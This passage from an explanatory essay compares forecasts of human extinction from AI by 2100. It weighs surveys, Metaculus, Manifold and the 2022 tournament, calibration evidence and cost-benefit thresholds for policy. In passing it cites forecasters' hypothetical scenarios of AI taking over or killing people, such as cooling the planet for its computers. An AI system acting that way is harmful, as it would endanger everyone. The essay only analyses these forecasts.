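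Ratios exaggerate some of this disagreement. Two superforecasters who put the risk at one in a million and one in a trillion would hardly differ about what to do, although their estimates are a million times apart. The disagreement among AI researchers matters more in practice. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* quotes quartiles of 1% and 25% from the December 2024 survey. The safety leaders' quartiles are 14% and 50%. Their range is narrower in relative terms, as we would expect from people invited for their shared concerns, but 15% of them still put the risk at 70% or more.

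Individual experts are unsure too. Murphy and colleagues divided the variation in the 2026 panel's earlier forecasts into disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty, and found that each made up about half. Most of the forecast questions were about AI progress rather than catastrophe, and forecasters could express their uncertainty by giving a range of dates or amounts. They can't do that with a single probability of extinction. Someone who answers 10% may be confident that the figure is close to 10%, or may have no idea and consider 1% and 40% equally reasonable.

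Better definitions would remove only some of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues conclude that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different views on when advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it is. Their conclusion is a judgement from a review of the field, not a measurement, but it is consistent with the tournament and the adversarial collaboration, where a shared definition and long discussion changed few people's views.

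### What the adjustments leave unexplained

Converting everything to AI extinction by 2100, with the ratios used above, gives the following rough figures.

| Source | As published | AI extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.4% |
| 2026 panel, superforecasters | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| Metaculus, Ragnarök series | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| 2026 panel, experts | 5% | 1.3% |
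| AI researchers | 10% | 2.5% |
| AIRO | 12.3% | 2% to 3% |
| 2022 tournament, AI experts | 3% | 3% |
| AI safety leaders | 25% | 6% |
| Hubinger | Over 10% in ten years | Over 10% |
| Manifold | 14% | 14% |

The estimates still range from 0.4% to 14%, a factor of 35. Errors in the conversions could account for some of this range. If extinction were half as likely after a takeover as Greenblatt thinks, the safety leaders' figure would be 3%, the same as the tournament experts'. But no single correction would close the gap between the superforecasters and Manifold's traders, at the two ends of the range, because both groups were already estimating the chance that humanity ends before 2100 and their answers needed almost no conversion.

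Expectations about government are another possible source of disagreement, and none of the questions controls for them. A reader commenting on Hanania's article suggests that some optimistic forecasters expect governments to ban or restrict the technology. A forecaster might think that unrestricted AI would have a 20% chance of killing everyone, but that governments have a 75% chance of stopping it in time. She would answer 5%. So would someone who expects no restrictions and puts the risk from unrestricted AI at only 5%. If governments then did nothing, only the first forecaster would have to raise her estimate, to 20%. Hidden assumptions like these can make forecasters' views look closer together or further apart than they are.

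After these adjustments, the estimates from markets and platforms do not form a separate group from the survey estimates. Metaculus's estimate is close to the superforecasters' at the bottom of the range, while Manifold's is higher than that of any survey or panel. The estimates from these two websites, both open to the public, therefore differ more than those of superforecasters and AI safety leaders. Neither website's rewards give forecasters an effective incentive to be accurate about extinction.

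The agreement between Metaculus and the superforecasters is weaker evidence than it appears, because both groups consist largely of people who forecast elections and economic figures for enjoyment, start from how often similar events have happened before, and can read one another's published estimates. The people who give higher figures mostly work on AI or came to the subject because it worried them. Forecasters' backgrounds separate the high estimates from the low ones better than whether the estimates came from a market, a forecasting platform or a survey.

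## Deciding how far to trust the forecasters

If people with low estimates of extinction risk had predicted other events better than people with high estimates, we would have a reason to favor their view of the risk. We can check this because thousands of forecasting questions have resolved, including 38 from the 2022 tournament.

### How often forecasts come true

Forecasting sites usually report accuracy as a Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, where an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 20% forecast of something that does not happen scores 0.04. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

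*Exploring Metaculus community predictions* reports a score of 0.126 for the community prediction, averaged over each question's whole life. Metaculus's own track record showed 0.092 for roughly the same questions because, by default, it scored the final forecast, made when the answer was often almost known. The score on yes-or-no questions about AI was 0.207, which some critics called "near chance". Metaculus replied that its AI forecasts clearly beat simple baselines.

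A poor Brier score can also mean that the questions were hard. Calibration is a fairer test, because even a forecaster who knows little can give probabilities that match how often events happen. In *Time preference effects in forecasting*, Hoga and Lehmann (2026) tested calibration on Metaculus questions listed by August 2024, which they sorted by hand into two kinds. Fixed-date questions included whether Republicans would control the US Senate after the 2022 election. Deadline questions asked whether something would happen before a given time, such as whether Emmanuel Macron would dissolve the French National Assembly before the end of his term. Events that forecasters gave a 25% chance happened 23.2% of the time on fixed-date questions, but only 17.1% of the time on deadline questions. The gap remained after Hoga and Lehmann balanced the topics and compared each forecaster's answers on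 the two kinds of question.

They attribute the gap to impatience. If the event happens early, Metaculus awards points straight away, but a forecaster who correctly expected nothing has to wait until the deadline. This is the reverse of the incentive on extinction questions, which favours answers that are too low. Someone who believes the chance is 17.1%, and values points now at 1.6 times points at the deadline, does best by reporting

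(0.171 × 1.6) / (0.171 × 1.6 + 0.829) = 25%

Extinction by 2100 is also a deadline event, but nobody would be rewarded early for predicting it, so forecasters' impatience is no reason to lower Metaculus's 1% estimate. Impatience may well have inflated the site's 33% estimate for a fall of at least 10% in the human population, because most forecasters would survive that and could be rewarded decades before 2100.

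Manifold's prices also tend to overstate the chance of "yes". *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* found that they were about eight percentage points too high early in a market's life, six at the midpoint and one near the end. The market on extinction by 2100 is still in its early years. Subtracting eight points from its 14% would give 6%. But the same subtraction would turn the 5% that one of the 2030 markets showed into a negative probability, so subtracting the average error across all prices can't correct a low one.

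*Manifold Markets isn't very good* quotes Manifold's own Brier score of 0.168 and Metaculus's own score of 0.111. Those scores cover different questions, but the article adds that Metaculus also seemed to do better on questions the two sites shared. In a contest run by Astral Codex Ten, Manifold also did worse than a simple average of forecasts from the same number of people.

wasabipesto, who built a site comparing Manifold, Metaculus, Kalshi and Polymarket, found prediction markets "pretty well calibrated" overall. A good overall record can hide large errors on particular subjects, though. According to *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), which analysed 58.7 million trades on Kalshi, events priced at 75 cents happened about 89% of the time in politics and 69% of the time in weather. Political traders were too timid and weather traders too bold. Nobody knows which of them traders in AI extinction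 would resemble.

### What happens over longer periods

Most of these records cover forecasts made shortly before the outcome was known. The longest time category in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* is "a month or more", so a contract with five weeks left falls in the same category as one with five years left.

Dillon's *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* covers longer horizons, using data from Metaculus and an older hobbyists' site called PredictionBook. On 798 Metaculus questions, the community was slightly less accurate over longer periods, with a Brier score of 0.151 when less than a year remained and 0.167 to 0.169 when more time remained. On PredictionBook, scores improved as the horizon lengthened, from 0.162 under a year to 0.140 beyond five years. The most likely reason is that people ask different questions about the distant future, many of them about things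 that probably won't happen, which are easy to score well on.

Calibration got worse on both sites as the wait grew longer, with forecasters more often expecting things that never happened. Dillon suggests that people are reluctant to give a low probability to a plausible story that has plenty of time to come true. This reluctance could raise estimates of AI extinction even among people who don't care about points.

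As a rough measure of the error, Dillon fitted a line to PredictionBook forecasts made more than five years ahead:

corrected probability = 0.859 × forecast − 0.109

The line turns a forecast of 50% into 32% and a forecast of 10% into −2%. Dillon did not intend it to be used to correct forecasts, and it can't correct one for extinction. Only 1,369 of the site's 47,548 predictions were made more than five years ahead, and none that has resolved can have been made 74 years ahead.

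### The first results from the 2022 tournament

The tournament gives a more direct test, because the people who forecast extinction also forecast events whose outcomes are now known. The Forecasting Research Institute published the results in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) and summarised them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved.

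Four of them concerned AI. The table shows the probability that each group had given to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
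| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The experts gave the olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. The four outcomes were far from independent, because the same improvements in language models lay behind all of them. Multiplying their ratios as if they were independent would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, which overstates the evidence. Counted as a single surprise, the outcomes favour the experts by between two and four to one.

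Yet across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Experts had also expected faster progress in climate technology than superforecasters had, and there the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $3.50 among experts and $4.50 among superforecasters. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while experts had forecast 0.60 million and superforecasters 0.32 million. Specialists may expect faster progress in their own field than outsiders do, and AI did progress quickly.

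Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical forecaster did no better than two mechanical rules, one that always predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical forecast, but it did not clearly beat the trend rule. The success of the no-change rule is no reason to think extinction risk is low, because the rule would put that risk at zero every year regardless of the actual danger.

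The institute also compared how accurately each participant predicted events with their long-run forecasts. Accurate and inaccurate forecasters gave similar probabilities of extinction; the correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This weakens one of the better reasons for preferring the low estimates, which was that participants who were good at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower probabilities of extinction. With only 38 questions, the comparison could have missed a modest link.

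The superforecasters' low figure could be partly due to their underestimating AI progress, but that probably doesn't explain all of it. Even when the organisers told them to assume advanced AI by 2070, their median estimate of the risk of AI extinction rose only to 1%, compared with the experts' 3%. The experts' estimates may need correcting too, because in 2026 the institute concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert on its newer panel was probably underestimating AI progress.

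More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### Why a record cannot separate 0.4% from 3%

Suppose two forecasters agree on every ordinary question, but when an event is very unlikely, one always says 0.4% and the other 3%. Each time such an event fails to happen, the evidence favours the first forecaster by a factor of

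0.996 / 0.970 = 1.027

An observer who began with even odds between them would be only 57% confident in the first after ten such questions in which the event did not happen. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 113 of these in a row. A single event that did happen would shift the odds toward the second by a factor of 7.5, which would cancel the evidence from about 76 that did not.

The forecasters' published scores would barely reflect the difference between forecasts of 3% and 0.4% for a rare event. If the event does not happen, the first forecast earns a Brier score of 0.0009 and the second earns 0.00002. If a tenth of all questions were of this kind, the two averages would differ by 0.00009. A change that small would almost always leave Metaculus's score of 0.126 the same to three decimal places.

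Narayanan and Kapoor give a more extreme example in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in July 2024 and reissued in October 2026. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but the second never gives a probability below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between zero and one, and the two forecasters answer different questions. For a 95% chance of the first forecaster scoring better, we would need on the order of a hundred million questions under a logarithmic score and a trillion under the Brier score. They conclude that nobody could detect a habit of overestimating rare risks.

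Those enormous numbers depend on the two people answering different questions, so that luck in which questions each one gets outweighs the small difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, their scores would differ only where the true probability was below 1%, and about 110,000 questions would be enough under the logarithmic score. With a minimum of 3% instead of 1%, about 12,000 would be enough. That is possible in principle, but Hoga and Lehmann found only 2,005 yes-or-no questions on all of Metaculus. And a forecaster who proved excellent at predicting rare election results might be very bad at predicting extinction.

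### Should governments use these numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor object to using forecasts of AI extinction in public policy, but not to academics or companies making them. A government that limits people's freedom, for example by restricting AI models that anyone can download, owes them a justification that reasonable people could accept. A forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, a trusted model or a good track record, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters have none of these for AI extinction.

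#### No reference class

The usual reply to the objection that AI extinction has no close precedent is that governments often face decisions without one and still do better with forecasts than without them. For example, in the winter of 2021 they had to decide how seriously to prepare for a full Russian invasion of Ukraine. The Metaculus community prediction rose from 34% in mid-December to 70% on 11 February, 13 days before the invasion, when some commentators were still arguing that it would not happen.

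That war was much easier to forecast than AI extinction, because wars between neighbours are common and anyone could look at photographs of the tanks. The example still shows that a forecaster can manage with a loose reference class, which Narayanan and Kapoor accept for politics. They say politics and AI extinction differ only in degree, so the dispute is over how loose the comparison can get before the forecast is worthless.

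#### No validated model

Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroid impacts without having seen one. They extrapolate from thousands of small impacts, and use data from nuclear weapons tests to work out how much dust would darken the sky long enough to ruin farming. For AI, people have tried to predict when human-level systems will arrive by estimating how many computations a brain performs. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions behind this method far weaker than those used for asteroids, and point out that it doesn't address whether we would lose control of such systems. The reasons tournament participants gave for their forecasts also seem to them no better than anyone's speculation. One was that AI might accidentally kill us by cooling the planet to make its computers run faster. Another was that AI might look for resources in space and leave us alone.

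Someone who has to act can argue that a decision needs some probability estimate, validated or not. Sarma and colleagues note that defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and recommend treating forecasts of advanced AI the same way. This partly supports the critics, since planners who can prepare without a probability hardly need one from a survey. But the money for preparing is limited, and whoever divides it between Taiwan and AI is judging how likely each danger is, even if nobody writes that judgement down.

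#### No record on rare events

The calculation with 0.4% and 3% supports this premise. The critics go further and argue that scoring rules push estimates up. Under a logarithmic score, someone who gives zero to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, while someone who gives 1% to a one-in-a-million event loses almost nothing. The critics think an unsure forecaster will therefore report the high end of her range.

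This part is less convincing. Take a forecaster who is 90% confident that the risk is 0.1%, but thinks there is a 10% chance that the worriers are right and it is 20%. Her probability of extinction is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.09%

The 2.09% figure is about twenty times the one she considers most likely, and it is the right one to use in a decision. She also gets her best expected score under a proper scoring rule by reporting it. She would be exaggerating only if she reported a higher figure.

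Narayanan and Kapoor also list reasons why estimates may be too high, such as worried people choosing to become forecasters. They set aside possible reasons for underestimates because they place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. That may be fair in a political argument, but it doesn't help find the most accurate number, and the tournament's failures on AI progress are evidence of underestimates. They argue more convincingly that, now that the 2022 medians are public, people paid to predict one another's answers can start from those medians, so later estimates may agree more closely even if nobody has learned more about the risk.

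#### What a wide range can settle

In a comment on the AI critic Gary Marcus's website, the researcher Aryeh Englander suggests starting with the decision and asking how high the risk would have to be to change it. Two invented policies show how this works. Suppose we value each of eight billion lives at $1 million, for a total of $8,000 trillion. A safety programme costs $80 billion and would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth. A long worldwide pause in AI development costs $80 trillion and would halve it. Each is worth its cost if the risk is above

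Programme: $80 billion / (0.1 × $8,000 trillion) = 0.01%

Pause: $80 trillion / (0.5 × $8,000 trillion) = 2%

Every estimate converted to AI extinction by 2100, from 0.4% to 14%, justifies the programme, so that decision doesn't depend on who is right. The pause is justified at the tournament experts' 3%, but not at the superforecasters' 0.4% or the 2026 experts' 1.3%. One of Hanania's readers argues that 2% and 17% call for similar policies. That is true of the programme, but whether it is true of the pause depends on what the pause would cost.

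Narayanan and Kapoor distrust this method when billions of lives are at stake, because even a guess of 1% can then justify almost anything. They prefer policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. A reader replied that because the risk is uncertain, we should also want policies that help if it is high.

The same reader questioned their claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger. That claim is also a forecast, and no reference class or validated model supports it. Whether it is true matters more than the size of the risk, because a pause that made extinction more likely would be a bad idea even at a risk of 50%. If a pause worked perfectly, the break-even risk in the example would fall from 2% to 1%.

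A government that declines to publish an estimate of the risk still makes one implicitly, and publishing it would at least let other people argue with it. If the government agrees that the $80 billion programme would work and still refuses to pay for it, it is acting as though the risk were below 0.01%.

Another reader pointed out that a low forecast may already assume we will act to prevent the disaster. If we were certain to deflect any asteroid heading for Earth, the probability of extinction by asteroid would be close to zero, but it would be a mistake to cancel the deflection programme for that reason. A policymaker deciding whether a policy is needed has to know the risk without it. For AI, that risk is hard even to define, because companies work on making their systems controllable anyway, as part of making a product people will buy.

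Published numbers can also mislead people who have no decision to make. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, which is about as high as the highest estimates in the converted list. The philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that alarming forecasts can raise the risk, because frightened people may hand power to anyone who promises safety.

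### Checking a published figure

The article that quoted Véliz had a headline about a "10% chance" of AI killing us all by 2030. Readers can judge how far to trust a figure like that by asking eight questions.

1. What is the event? Here it is the death of all humans, which is clearer than most, though it leaves out a permanent loss of control.
2. What is the deadline? The headline has 2030, but Hubinger's forecast was for the next decade. If the risk were the same every year, 10% over ten years would be about 4% by the 2030 World Cup, the date the article uses. It would be lower still if the danger grows as AI improves.
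3. Does the figure assume anything, such as the arrival of superhuman AI or a lack of regulation? Hubinger's post stated no conditions, so readers cannot tell what he expected governments to do.
4. Who produced it? Hubinger alone did, not the "whistleblower" whom the article credits.
5. Is it a median, a mean or something else? It is one man's lower limit, since he wrote "more than" 10%.
6. Do those who made it have a record, or a reward for being right? Hubinger had no reward, and the article mentions no record. A good record on AI progress would count for something, but it could not confirm the 10%.
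7. Are the other figures in the article comparable? It sets a 30.5% chance that AI kills most of humanity by 2200, from nine forecasters, against the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction by 2100. The first allows an extra century and many survivors.
8. Would a different number change what you do? The article opens by asking, half seriously, why anyone should still pay into a pension. At 10% you would have a 90% chance of living in a world where you may need the money, and at 4% a 96% chance, so you should keep paying in either way.
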